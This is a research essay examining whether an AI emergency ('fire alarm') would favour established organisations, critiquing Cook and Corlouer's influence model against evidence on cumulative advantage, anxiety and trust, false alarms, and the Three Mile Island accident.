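| Yearly decay rate | 0.25 | none | 0.03 | none |

The default numbers therefore don't reflect the central claim. An organisation with twice the influence pays 19% less per unit of further influence both before and during the alarm. Only the feedback exponent for research rises when the alarm sounds, so past research becomes more useful for making further gains but past influence does not. Cook and Corlouer expect a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading AI company, to do the last useful research, and those people can build on whatever research exists by then.

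Cook and Corlouer do not explain the difference. It does not affect their main spending schedules, which they calculated without a fire alarm. But running the model with an alarm and the default inputs does not test whether panic favours established organisations. That test would require raising alpha for the alarm phase, for example to 0.6, where doubling influence cuts the price by 34%.

With the default numbers, the established organisation's advantage does grow in one respect during the alarm. Eta falls to 0.1, so the spending needed for a given gain is proportional to I^(−3), and an organisation with twice the influence needs only an eighth of the money instead of 35%. The advantage grows because extra dollars have become nearly useless, which makes it harder for the smaller organisation to catch up by spending. This would happen even if nobody became more inclined to defer.

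Cook and Corlouer lowered eta after weighing reasons on both sides. Besides poor coordination, warier AI companies and the weaker pull of money, they mention that the most useful technical work may be possible only in highly secure environments, to avoid leaks to rival companies. They also list six reasons why spending might achieve more during an alarm:

- Opportunities arise that did not exist before.
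- It becomes clear what AGI will look like.
- Organisations can carry out plans that they refined beforehand.
- They can take risks that would have damaged their reputation earlier.
- Some people work harder.
- Some people become more open to the idea of AI safety once they see how capable the systems are.

Eta measures only how quickly returns diminish, and many of these reasons have little to do with that. If people become more open to AI safety, every dollar that any organisation spends achieves more, from the first to the last. A user of the model could represent that better by choosing a higher competition factor for the alarm phase. Changing eta also makes the comparison between the two phases depend on whether money is counted in dollars or in millions, which is a problem for any conclusion about when to spend.

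The reasons about plans and reputation come closest to the claim about established organisations. An organisation needs time to refine a plan, and it can only risk a reputation it already has. The risk-taking also suggests that trust is partly something to use up. An organisation that has spent years avoiding controversy might publicly call for a halt to a company's work, knowing that it will not need the company's goodwill a year later. The equation has no term for influence used up in this way.

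### Cumulative advantage in other fields

Sociologists have long studied this kind of feedback as cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which makes their next success more likely. *Top performers and top journals* (2026), a study of scientific publishing, notes that Merton also applied the idea to institutions, and that in this account the poor become "relatively poorer". Cook and Corlouer assume a weaker effect. If two organisations spend the same amount in the alarm phase, the smaller one falls further behind in relative terms only if alpha is above 1. At a lower alpha, it could still fall further behind if the larger one's reputation attracted more donations.

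The feedback term is almost identical to preferential attachment, a rule used in network research. Under this rule, the chance that a new scientific paper cites an older one depends on the older paper's citation count raised to some power. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014) shows simulated networks with powers of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The first two look fairly similar, but at 1.5 a few "superhubs" attract almost all the links.

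Most measured powers are far above 0.3. Golosovsky's *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) reports about 1.25 for citations to scientific papers and patents, and 0.8 to 0.9 for networks of scientific collaborators and film actors. *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (2013) cites earlier measurements between 0.8 and 1.0. It also describes a network of scientific collaborators in which the power was 1 up to about 500 links and lower beyond that. If influence behaves similarly, alpha would fall as an organisation grew, as one would expect if the easy opportunities run out. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that treating alpha as constant is a limitation of their model.

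Network models also usually include a small constant that lets newcomers attract their first links. Golosovsky reports that this constant is typically about 1, so a paper with no citations attracts new ones as if it already had one. The influence equation has no such constant, so for any positive alpha, the price of influence rises without limit as an organisation's existing influence approaches zero. This exaggerates the difficulties of a complete newcomer, such as a scientist nobody had heard of a month before the emergency.

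Copying the network figures into the model would be a mistake, because growth that seems to come from size may come from quality. An airport may attract new flights because it already has many, or because it serves a big city. In *Spatial Dependence in Directed Preferential-Attachment Networks*, Li and Wang (2026) simulated networks in which some airports were inherently more attractive than others and the true power was 0.5. A common method that ignores such differences gave an estimate of about 0.85. For actual flights within the United States, their calibrated estimates were 0.15 to 0.2. They call these checks exploratory, partly because daily records don't show the order of flights, which makes the power look smaller than it is.

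### What data could estimate alpha

Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) prove in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* that records of organisations over many years cannot show, on their own, whether having influence helps an organisation gain more of it. Their simplest example compares two procedures. In the first, someone draws a ball from an urn containing one red and one black ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times, so that early luck turns into a lasting majority. In the second, someone picks a probability of black at random at the start and then keeps it fixed. Any given sequence of colours is equally likely under both procedures, so no statistical test can tell them apart.

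The urn has a direct parallel in politics. If ministers consult the same three institutes for twenty years, early access may have led to later access, or the institutes may have been better all along. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to study organisations that gained influence by chance, or nearly so.

A University College London release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), describes four experiments of this kind on websites, in which researchers gave some people an undeserved head start. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they donated to 100 of 200 projects that had no funding yet. Of the projects they helped, 70% attracted further donations, compared with 39% of the rest. Arbitrary help also benefited reviewers, Wikipedia editors and people who had started petitions. But doubling the donation did not double the success,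 as it would have if alpha were 1. The help also made the most difference to those who had started with very little.

A follow-up experiment on political petitions comes closer to measuring alpha, because it varied the size of the head start. For *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) posted 400 petitions about economic inequality in the United States and randomly gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. They then counted how many other people signed.

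| Signatures given | Average further signatures | Average excluding people who signed several of the petitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

If the number of further signatures is proportional to the number already there raised to the power alpha, plotting their logarithms gives a straight line with slope alpha. A rough fit to these averages gives an alpha of 0.03 for all signatures and 0.19 without the repeat signers. Van de Rijt and colleagues don't estimate alpha, and four averages are too few to estimate it reliably. They conclude that the effect is small, since it took about 150 initial signatures to produce one more. The effect was statistically significant only when they left out the repeat signers, one of whom had signed 321 of the 400 petitions.

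The experiment isolated the effect of seeing that strangers have already signed. It kept the number of signatures too low for a petition to reach the site's front page, and the extra signatures did not lead anyone to hear about a petition from a friend. An organisation known to ministers also benefits from visibility and personal contacts, so its alpha could be considerably higher.

Funding decisions provide a less artificial test. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that gave grants to recent PhDs whose review scores were above a strict threshold. Applicants just above and just below it were nearly identical. Over the next eight years, those just above won more than twice as much funding as those just below, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. They did not publish more or receive more citations,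 so measured research output does not explain the gap. Part of the explanation is that 40% of the losers applied for the next grant in the series, compared with 59% of the winners.

The same method could work for organisations that try to influence AI policy. A funder could compare groups that narrowly won a grant, or a seat on an advisory body, with groups that narrowly missed out, and track how often officials later met each group or how often its proposals appeared in legislation. The funder would also need to record each group's spending, to separate the effect of alpha from that of eta. As in the Dutch study, it should count the groups that stopped trying, because an organisation that gives up after one rejection has not faced a higher price.

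Unlike signatures or euros, influence has no natural unit, and the choice of scale affects alpha. If alpha is 0.3 on one scale, the same growth gives an alpha of 0.65 on a scale where every score is squared. Comparisons between studies therefore make sense only if the studies measure influence in the same way.

None of these studies took place during an emergency, so they don't test the claim about how alpha changes when an alarm sounds. A researcher testing it would need to measure the influence of many organisations beforehand and compare how strongly it predicted their gains before and during the alarm phase. Lasting differences in quality would distort both figures, and Li and Wang's simulations suggest the distortions might not cancel out. Even a method designed to allow for differences in attractiveness gave an estimate of 0.43 when the true power was 0, and only 0.67 when it was 0.8.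 With errors like these, a rise in alpha from 0.3 to 0.6 during an emergency could show up as a rise of less than 0.1.

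## Experiments on anxiety and whom people trust

Frightened people come to trust some organisations more, mainly those whose work concerns the danger. The main evidence comes from the political scientists Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian, who made people anxious about a threat and then asked them whom they trusted. Their book *Anxious Politics* (2015) covers public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change. Their experiments test fairly directly whether an alarm makes people look for organisations to defer to, but they don't test the downsides of the resulting influence.

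### Smallpox and swine flu

In 2011, Albertson and Gadarian worked with the polling company YouGov to show a representative sample of 600 Americans a news article about a fictional smallpox outbreak in Cleveland. Some readers, chosen at random, read that the outbreak was happening now, and the rest read that it had happened 25 years earlier. Those who read about a current outbreak became more anxious. Everyone then rated, on a four-point scale, how much they trusted more than a dozen people and organisations. Albertson and Gadarian gave the main results in an article for Good Authority, a political science website.

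| Organisation or person | Effect of the current outbreak on the share expressing high trust |
|---|---|
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | +12 percentage points |
| Department of Health and Human Services | +10 percentage points |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | +9 percentage points |
| Internal Revenue Service (the tax authority) | No effect |
| The president | No effect |

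The television presenter Oprah Winfrey was also on the list, and she gained nothing either.

In *Did that Scare You?*, Albertson and Gadarian describe how they chose the article. They started with nine unfamiliar diseases that had vivid symptoms and asked a small group of students how each made them feel. They then wrote news stories about the three most frightening and tested them on 360 people online. Some pairs of stories differed in whether the outbreak was in the United States or Canada, others in whether it affected people or cows. The smallpox stories, which differed in date, produced the biggest difference in anxiety.

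A current outbreak is more frightening than an old one, but it also gives the CDC something to do, and readers might rate the agency more highly for that reason alone. An earlier experiment on H1N1 (swine flu) is less open to this objection because everyone in it thought about the same current disease. In 2010, researchers asked 156 University of Texas students to write either about what worried them about H1N1 or simply about their thoughts on it. Those who wrote about their worries trusted medical experts more and had more confidence in the federal government's ability to handle the threat, but not in President Obama's.

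Grossmann (2020) interviewed the two researchers about this study in *How Anxiety and Crises Change Our Political Behavior*. Gadarian said the students' anxiety had not been high. The only measure of what the students did, rather than what they said, was their choice of a thank-you gift, either a pen or a bottle of hand sanitiser, each worth about 50 cents. The worried group took the sanitiser slightly more often, but the difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

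Twelve percentage points is a large effect for a single news article, but the experiments measured only stated trust, and did so within minutes. Participants did not have to follow the CDC's instructions or choose between its plan and another. The experiments also cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of an established position, since the CDC had both. Researchers would need to compare how much trust participants gained in two equally expert organisations, one famous and one obscure.

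The result for the president counts against the simplest version of the claim, that already having influence is enough to attract deference. He started with at least as much influence as anyone else on the list, yet anxiety did not increase trust in him. On that version of the claim, it should have increased trust in him at least as much as in the FDA.

### Threats that divide the parties

The results for immigration were different. Anxious participants, Democrats as well as Republicans, trusted Republican politicians more and Democratic ones, including Obama, less. Albertson and Gadarian explain this by issue ownership, voters' tendency to regard one party as better at handling a given subject. At the time, Americans consistently rated the Republicans as better on immigration. In the book's concluding chapter, *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, they suggest that worried people may turn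 to the party that seems able to act, even if they dislike what it would do.

In the health studies, by contrast, anxiety did not lower trust in anyone, even bodies with no medical role, such as the tax authority and the Federal Reserve. Blame may explain part of the difference. Albertson and Gadarian (2015), in *Don't Worry, Be Trusting?*, argue that anxiety raises trust in those who seem able to remove a threat and lowers it in those who seem responsible for it. Few people would blame a government for smallpox, but many blame one for its immigration policy. Whether anxiety raises trust in an organisation therefore depends on how people explain the danger.

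How people become anxious also matters. Anxious Democrats moved towards restrictive policies when participants listed their own worries about immigration, but Democrats did not change their policy views when they watched campaign advertisements with threatening images and frightening music. An organisation that is visibly trying to frighten people may therefore persuade only those who already agree with it. On climate change, where the Democrats had the advantage, anxious members of both parties became more supportive of Democratic policies such as stricter fuel efficiency standards.

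These results suggest that gaining influence through ties to AI companies is risky. If the public blamed those companies for an emergency, an organisation known for its access to them could lose trust while an independent one gained it.

The health results also may not hold today. Gadarian told Grossmann that the experiments represent a world in which the president lets the CDC take charge and does not contradict it. That was no longer the case by the time of the interview, in March 2020. In more recent polling, reported in KFF's *The Sad State of Trust in the CDC and FDA*, fewer than half of Americans are confident that the two agencies can carry out their core duties, and trust in them depends heavily on party. A new outbreak might produce something closer to the immigration pattern.

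### Why frightened people might defer

People could defer in an emergency for several reasons, and each reason favours a different kind of organisation.

| Reason for deferring | Example | Who should gain |
|---|---|---|
| No time to check | A family has ten minutes to leave before a flood | Whoever is most familiar or speaks first |
| Lack of expertise | A parent cannot tell whether a rash is dangerous | Bodies with knowledge of that particular threat |
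| Wish for reassurance | A saver wants to hear that the bank is sound | Anyone who sounds calm and in control, competent or not |
| Need for a single plan | A quarantine works only if everyone follows the same rules | The one body that everybody expects the others to follow |
| Shared blame | A minister wants to be able to say later that the advisers agreed | Bodies with official standing, even if the minister privately doubts them |

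The smallpox results best fit the explanation based on lack of expertise. The president and Oprah Winfrey were at least as familiar as the FDA, and either might have been reassuring, but only the medical bodies gained trust. Albertson and Gadarian cite earlier research in which distress made people less confident in their own choices, which would make an expert's judgement more attractive. The expert can be wrong, and they give the example of parents worried about autism who trusted Andrew Wakefield, the doctor whose study linking it to a childhood vaccine was later debunked.

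Reassurance probably plays some part too. In *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, the opening chapter of their book, Albertson and Gadarian describe trust as a way of controlling an unpleasant emotion, because someone who trusts an institution can stop worrying and stop monitoring it. This makes manipulation possible, and they cite a theoretical model by Lupia and Menning in which politicians win support for bad policies by raising false fears. The tactic works best with distant or abstract threats, where citizens get little feedback about whether the danger was real.

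The same chapter points out that people can wash their hands on their own but cannot organise a vaccination programme alone. This need for a single plan is close to what Cook and Corlouer mean by organisations that can carry one out. It would also give the greatest advantage to whichever body is ahead, since people who want to coordinate have a reason to choose the one others are already choosing, even if a rival is slightly better. The experiments did not test this, because each participant answered alone and gained nothing by agreeing with the others. Participants also had no deadline and no decision to defend afterwards, so the studies provide little evidence about time pressure or blame.

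This distinction matters to a philanthropic funder because grants can pay for expertise and, over some years, a public record of it, but they can rarely give a charity official standing. If ministers follow advice mainly to protect themselves from blame, an expert charity may therefore have to work through a government body.

### What people do with a warning

Sociologists who study disasters have long regarded mass panic as rare. People who receive a warning more often do too little, or take time to check whether it is true. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* divides the response to a warning into two phases. People first receive the warning, understand it and decide whether to believe it. They then work out what the risk is, whether it applies to them and what to do. A warning can fail at any of these steps, and the sender's credibility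 affects whether it does.

People do much of this checking together, comparing information with those around them until they have a shared idea of what is going on. Researchers call this milling. In January 2018, everyone in Hawaii was mistakenly alerted that a ballistic missile was on its way, and the authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, neighbours talked in their driveways and exchanged messages online. Many listened for air raid sirens and heard none. Some found reassurance in posts by Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress for Hawaii, who had no role in the warning system but was a recognisable official with an answer.

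Two years later, a siren and a loudspeaker message warned residents of Carnation, Washington, that the dam above the town had failed. This was another false alarm, but residents believed they had at most an hour to escape the flood. One of them, driving home on the wrong side of the road, was astonished to see cars in the other lane still waiting at a traffic light.

In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, Shirado (2022) studied the same tendency in an online game with 2,786 players. In groups of about 15, each player received a dollar and could pay half of it at any time to escape a "disaster" that might come. One player in each group knew in advance whether it would. The others knew that someone had this information, but not who. In some groups, players could send "safe" or "danger" signals to the players they were linked to, and everyone earned five cents for each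 other player who chose correctly, so they had a reason to be honest.

When a disaster was on its way, about 80% of players failed to evacuate in the first round. Communication did not help, because false "safe" signals drowned out the true warnings. About 23% of players escaped in groups that could not communicate, compared with 19% to 21% in groups that could. The cause looks similar to the pluralistic ignorance in the smoke-filled room experiment, except that these players openly told one another they were safe.

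Groups did better with practice, especially if players could choose whom to listen to. Between rounds, some groups could add or drop links after seeing how other players had just done. Over four rounds, the share who evacuated in time rose by 47 percentage points in these groups, compared with 33 points where the links were fixed and 22 where players could not communicate. This supports the idea that people follow those with a good record, but those records took several disasters to form. Before a first emergency, people can judge an organisation only by how it has handled other things. Players had a dollar at stake, so the game is better evidence about how signals spread than about fear.

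The word "panic" in Cook and Corlouer's claim is therefore misleading if it suggests a crowd that follows the nearest leader. "Anxiety" fits the research better. Anxious people look for guidance, but they compare several sources, which gives friends and rival organisations a chance to contradict the established source. People can do this and still defer to official advice, because they mostly check whether the danger is real and what others are doing, and rarely check the reasoning behind the advice. Checking takes time, which matters more if an alarm phase lasts 38 minutes than if it lasts half a year.

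*Opinion Dynamics and Collective Risk Perception* (Giardini and Vilone, 2021) cites research in which people trusted a source more when it seemed knowledgeable and had little to gain from their decision. Other studies it cites found that people typically regard doctors, friends and environmental groups as the most credible sources. An AI company that warns about its own product may seem knowledgeable but still appear to have something to gain.

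### A simulation prompted by the L'Aquila earthquake

Trusting an institution can also be dangerous when the institution is wrong. In April 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian town of L'Aquila. A few days earlier, members of a government commission on major risks had issued a reassuring statement about tremors in the area. Many survivors said they had relied on it, and prosecutors argued that it had led people to stay indoors after the first shocks that night. People whose advice others trust can also be blamed for the outcome. Six scientists were prosecuted in the L'Aquila case and were acquitted in 2015.

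Giardini and Vilone built a simulation to study how official messages about risk mix with what people already think and what they hear from one another. Each of 1,000 simulated people, or agents, has an opinion between 0 (certain that nothing will happen) and 1 (certain of disaster). The institution announces its own estimate, and each agent moves towards it in proportion to trust:

new opinion = old opinion + trust × (official estimate − old opinion)

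The agent then adjusts the result for its sensitivity to risk. A sensitive agent moves it halfway to 1, an insensitive agent moves it halfway to 0, and a neutral agent leaves it unchanged. Next, agents talk in pairs and adjust their opinions again by similar rules. Agents who are more worried are more likely to speak, and those with less trust in the institution have more trust in other people.

Suppose an agent with an opinion of 0.5 hears an official estimate of 0.2. The table gives its opinion after this first step.

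| Trust in the institution | Insensitive agent | Neutral agent | Sensitive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

Doubling trust moves the opinion by 0.12 at most, while going from an insensitive agent to a sensitive one moves it by 0.50. In the full simulation, too, sensitivity to risk influenced the final opinions more than trust in the institution did. More trust made the population calmer when the official estimate was a reassuring 0.2, but it made almost no difference when the estimate was an alarming 0.8.

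Alarm also spread more easily than reassurance. Without any institution, every agent ended up completely convinced that disaster was coming. Adding news media raised average alarm, even though the media were equally likely to exaggerate the official estimate, play it down or report it accurately. The shape of the social network made little difference.

If real people behaved like this, a trusted organisation would be better at calming the public than at alerting it, and building trust over years would do little to make its warnings more effective. But the main result depends heavily on the model's rules. A sensitive and an insensitive agent who start from the same point end each adjustment exactly 0.5 apart, whatever the message and however much they trust its source. Giardini and Vilone acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model to data on real opinions. In the simulation, worried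 agents talked more, whereas among Shirado's players reassurance spread further than warnings, at least at first.

The simulation keeps trust constant, so it cannot show whether an alarm increases trust. It does suggest that even if people trust an organisation more after an alarm, how seriously they take the danger may depend more on their own attitude to risk than on the organisation's advice.

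### False alarms

An organisation that raises an alarm risks being wrong, and people may then ignore its next warning. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory by threatening people with painful shocks and then cancelling the shocks. According to Nautilus, each false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy.

More recent evidence suggests the effect is real but often small. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an online experiment with members of the British public. In each of ten rounds, which represented seasons, participants received 500 points and a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, with a warning if that chance was 60% or more. They then stated how many points they would pay for protection. For the first nine seasons,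 one group received accurate probabilities, another received forecasts that tended to produce false alarms, and a third received forecasts that tended to miss extreme weather.

| Forecasts received | Seasons with a false alarm | Seasons with a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 13% | 13% |
| Prone to false alarms | 48% | 14% |
| Prone to missed alarms | 13% | 47% |

About 58% of warnings were false in the group prone to false alarms, compared with roughly 25% in the accurate group. Participants who had experienced these false alarms paid less for protection when a later warning came. They still paid more when the forecast probability was higher, and this probability affected their decisions much more than past errors did. Participants who had experienced missed alarms spent more on protection whether or not there was a warning, as if they no longer believed reassuring forecasts.

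Studies outside the laboratory disagree about how much false alarms matter. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false. Yet a 2019 survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-east, described in Nautilus, found that residents of areas with many false alarms were among the most likely to take shelter. They were also very bad at estimating how often the warnings were false. In Carnation, by contrast, the dam siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time, but nobody joined him. Tornado warnings may stay credible partly because they usually accompany visible bad weather, whereas Carnation's residents had only the siren to judge by.

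The damage may not grow steadily with each false alarm. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had experienced a false alarm were slower to make way after a later warning than drivers who had received only true ones. Two false alarms were no worse than one. If this applied to organisations, the first false alarm would do the most damage. But the drivers were responding to an automatic signal, and people may judge an organisation that chose to warn them more harshly than a machine that malfunctioned.

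How an organisation words its warnings probably matters too. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, people stop complying fastest when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. The paper recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, much as fire services do with danger ratings, and warns that an institution can lose a great deal of trust by missing an eruption. This suggests that if three years passed without AGI, an organisation that had given a 20% chance of it in that time would lose less credibility than one that had announced a date.

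## The Three Mile Island accident, 1979

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the company that ran the plant lost its credibility within about three days. A little-known government engineer then became the source that reporters and officials believed. Unlike the participants in Albertson and Gadarian's experiments, residents had to decide whether to leave their homes, and the people advising them contradicted one another.

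### The early assurances

At about four in the morning on Wednesday 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed from misleading instrument readings that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, though nobody knew this until years later.

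The utility, Metropolitan Edison, told the state and the press that no significant radiation had escaped. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relied on the company when he announced that morning that everything was under control. He learned almost immediately that monitors had picked up radiation outside the plant. In the afternoon he told reporters that the company had given out conflicting information and that the situation was more complex than the company had first led the state to believe. The company had vented radioactive steam around midday. When Scranton asked Jack Herbein, a company vice-president, why he hadn't mentioned this to the press, Herbein replied that it hadn't come up.

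Federal experts did little better at first. On Thursday an official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, told reporters that the danger to people outside the plant was over. On Friday morning a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirems of radiation an hour above a vent. An hour at that level would expose a person to roughly ten years' worth of natural background radiation. By coincidence, NRC staff near Washington had just calculated the same figure for ground level. They took the reading as confirmation and advised Pennsylvania to evacuate the area, while the state's radiation specialists saw no need.

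The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then told Governor Dick Thornburgh that an evacuation was unnecessary. Thornburgh advised everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. About two hours later he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Meanwhile, Herbein gave reporters a much lower radiation figure than the one they had already heard. When they pressed him, he said he didn't see why the company should tell them everything it did.

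### Denton takes over

President Jimmy Carter sent Harold Denton, the head of the NRC's reactor office, to the plant as his personal envoy. Denton arrived on Friday afternoon with a team of specialists and set up direct communications with the NRC's staff near Washington. He later said he had found "absolute chaos" at the plant, according to Power Magazine. The White House arranged for him to be the only official source on the state of the reactor and left announcements about evacuation to Thornburgh.

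On Saturday morning Herbein told reporters that he thought the crisis was over. Denton said soon afterwards that it wasn't, and the company stopped holding its own briefings. That evening the Associated Press reported a fear from NRC headquarters that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode within days. Denton appeared with Thornburgh late that night and said there was no immediate danger. NRC specialists later established that the bubble held too little oxygen to explode.

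Carter, who had trained as a nuclear engineer, toured the control room on Sunday with Denton and Thornburgh. The Pennsylvania broadcaster WITF (2024) recounts that he told residents radiation levels were safe and promised an investigation. Denton had been there for two days when the governor's press officer introduced him to reporters as someone "who you now know well", according to the transcript *Three Mile Island press conference* (1979).

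*Carter Visit has Calming Effect* (Kershner, 1979), an article in the local Evening Sentinel, reported that the visit calmed many people in the area. But that same afternoon, Denton reported that the fuel was cooling and that he was convinced the bubble was shrinking. Residents may have felt better because the President came, because they believed Denton, or because the reactor really was safer.

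A week later, Kershner (1979), in *Harold Denton*, wrote that if anyone came close to being a hero of the crisis, it was Denton. Angry reporters had bombarded him with hostile questions at his first news conference. Later tributes are warmer. Energy Voice mentions an editorial that called him a "father-figure" to thousands of traumatised people, and The New York Times' *Harold R. Denton, Voice of Comfort at Three Mile Island, Dies* (2017) describes his transformation "overnight" from a faceless functionary into a very visible expert. Obituaries tend to flatter their subjects, so Kershner's article, written soon after the events, is better evidence that Denton's standing rose at the time.

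### Who left

Thornburgh's advice to leave applied to about 3,500 people, by the usual estimate, but about 144,000 left. Even if each of those 3,500 people had taken three relatives along, only 14,000 would have left.

The figure of 144,000 comes from a telephone survey of about 1,500 households in July and August 1979, which Budnitz (1980) summarised for the NRC in *Research Information Letter # 82*. The researchers interviewed 1,000 households within 15 miles of the plant and smaller numbers at distances of up to 55 miles. They estimated that 39% of the population within 15 miles had left. On average, those who left travelled 100 miles and stayed away for five days, mostly with friends or relatives. Households that evacuated spent an average of $198. Other surveys produced somewhat higher estimates of the number who left.

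People clearly did not treat the official advice as a boundary between safety and danger. A parent six miles from the plant would have heard in the morning to keep the windows shut, and at lunchtime that toddlers a mile closer should leave. That parent could reasonably conclude that officials were worried and unsure, using the governor's announcement as evidence without deferring to his judgement about who should go. This fits the research on warnings, in which people compare several sources before acting. Budnitz adds that the state never declared a formal emergency, which left the people in charge of public safety unsure who was responsible for what.

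Most of those who left went on Friday, before Denton had much chance to win their confidence, so the exodus reflects the confusion of the first three days more than their opinion of him. If the average evacuee stayed away for five days, many were back by the middle of the following week, although Thornburgh did not withdraw his advice until 9 April. Denton's briefings may have encouraged them to return, but so may their jobs and the cost of staying away.

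### What the surveys found about trust

The investigation Carter had promised became the Kemeny Commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. Its staff and a group of university researchers studied the accident's psychological effects. *Technical Staff Analysis Report on Behavioral Effects* (Dohrenwend, Dohrenwend and colleagues, 1979) combined surveys of about 2,500 people, including heads of household within 20 miles of the plant, mothers of young children, teenagers and nuclear workers.

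Distrust of federal authorities, state authorities and the utilities was high immediately after the accident. It had fallen somewhat by May but stayed above the national average through the end of the study in September. Workers at Three Mile Island shared the public's distrust of government but generally trusted the utilities. So did workers at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant about 40 miles away that served as a comparison.

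According to the newspapers, Denton, a federal official, had become the most believed man in Pennsylvania, yet these results show that people living near the plant remained unusually distrustful of the federal government. Both can be true if trust in Denton did not extend to his employer. The summary of the survey findings combines distrust of the different authorities, so it can't show whether residents trusted the NRC more than the company.

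The early figures are also shaky, because only 50 heads of household answered the April questionnaire. With a sample that small, a percentage can easily be off by 14 points in either direction. The finding that workers and nearby residents held opposite views of the utilities after the accident is better supported, because the researchers interviewed several hundred of each later in the summer. Workers may have trusted the utilities because they understood the plant, because they knew the managers, or because the utilities paid their wages.

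### Standing, honesty and competence

The Kemeny Commission found that Metropolitan Edison lost credibility with officials and journalists because of how it handled information in the first three days, partly because it was slow to confirm bad news. The company owned the plant, employed the people in the control room and had the first information about everything that happened there, so it should have gained from the emergency if existing influence were enough to attract deference. Albertson and Gadarian's account of blame predicts the loss, since the company was responsible for the danger it was describing.

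The loss also conflicts with Cook and Corlouer's model, which assumes that influence does not decay during the alarm phase. Trust in the company collapsed far faster than even the model's ordinary rate of decay would allow. The company's power lasted longer because its staff still had to run the reactor, though now with Denton's team watching them.

Denton's official position explains part of his rise. Carter would not have sent him without it, and reporters would have had less reason to listen to him without Carter's backing and the exclusive right to brief the press. An equally able professor of nuclear engineering would probably have been one of many experts on the evening news. But Hendrie outranked Denton in the same agency and did not become the crisis's trusted spokesman, so position can't be the whole explanation. Hendrie was near Washington, working from poor information, while Denton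 could see the plant's data and question its engineers.

People also thought Denton was honest. Thornburgh, quoted in Power Magazine, praised his "easy manner" and "apparent candor". "Apparent" is a careful word, since listeners could judge how frank Denton sounded more easily than whether he was right. On Friday morning, before he left for Pennsylvania, he had supported the mistaken recommendation to evacuate. Contradicting Herbein's claim that the crisis was over probably helped him, because an official who refuses to announce good news too early is easier to believe when he does announce it.

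Dishonesty alone does not explain Metropolitan Edison's failure. The Kemeny Commission found no systematic attempt at a cover-up and reported that many official sources were themselves confused. Timing also favoured Denton, who gave most of his reassurances as the reactor was cooling down. The company had given its own while the core was in serious trouble. If Denton had been the spokesman on Wednesday, relying on the same faulty instruments, he might have made the same mistakes.

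A person seems to have needed official standing to become the main spokesman, and among the candidates who had it, people believed those who seemed candid and knowledgeable about the plant. A single case can't show how much each factor contributed.

### The commission's findings and a new industry body

In October 1979, the Kemeny Commission traced the accident mainly to failures by people and organisations, including poor training, confusing procedures and an industry-wide belief that reactors were already safe enough. It was almost as hard on the NRC as on the company, and recommended replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five-member commission but replaced Hendrie as chairman. The agency kept its legal role, and a reorganisation in 1980 gave the chairman more power in emergencies.

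The utilities had started to organise before the commission's report called for the industry to set and enforce its own standards. In a Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting transcript, a director of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) recalls that in April and May 1979 many in the industry saw that they "had best establish a mechanism to help each other focus on safety". The institute opened that December, with a retired admiral, Eugene Wilkinson, as its president.

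INPO had no legal power over the companies that founded it. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of the industry's self-regulation, argues that they obeyed it because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all the others. Jeff Place of INPO still makes this argument to newcomers. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), he warns that a significant event at any plant "creates challenges for the entire industry".

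A shared interest in safety does not stop a company from leaving the expense to others, so INPO needed a way to put pressure on individual members. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, sets out how it does this:

1. A team that includes staff from other utilities inspects a plant in detail. The industry helps to write the standards, but INPO has the final decision.
2. INPO gives the company a confidential report and a performance rating, which affects what the plant pays for insurance.
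3. If the company fails to fix the problems, INPO can take them to its board of directors. Its pressure has led companies to replace executives and can lead to the shutdown of a plant.

Claims Journal (2010), an insurance publication, attributes INPO's success to these private but highly critical reviews and to the involvement of chief executives from every nuclear utility. Confidentiality makes it easier for engineers to admit mistakes, but it also means the public has to take the results on trust.

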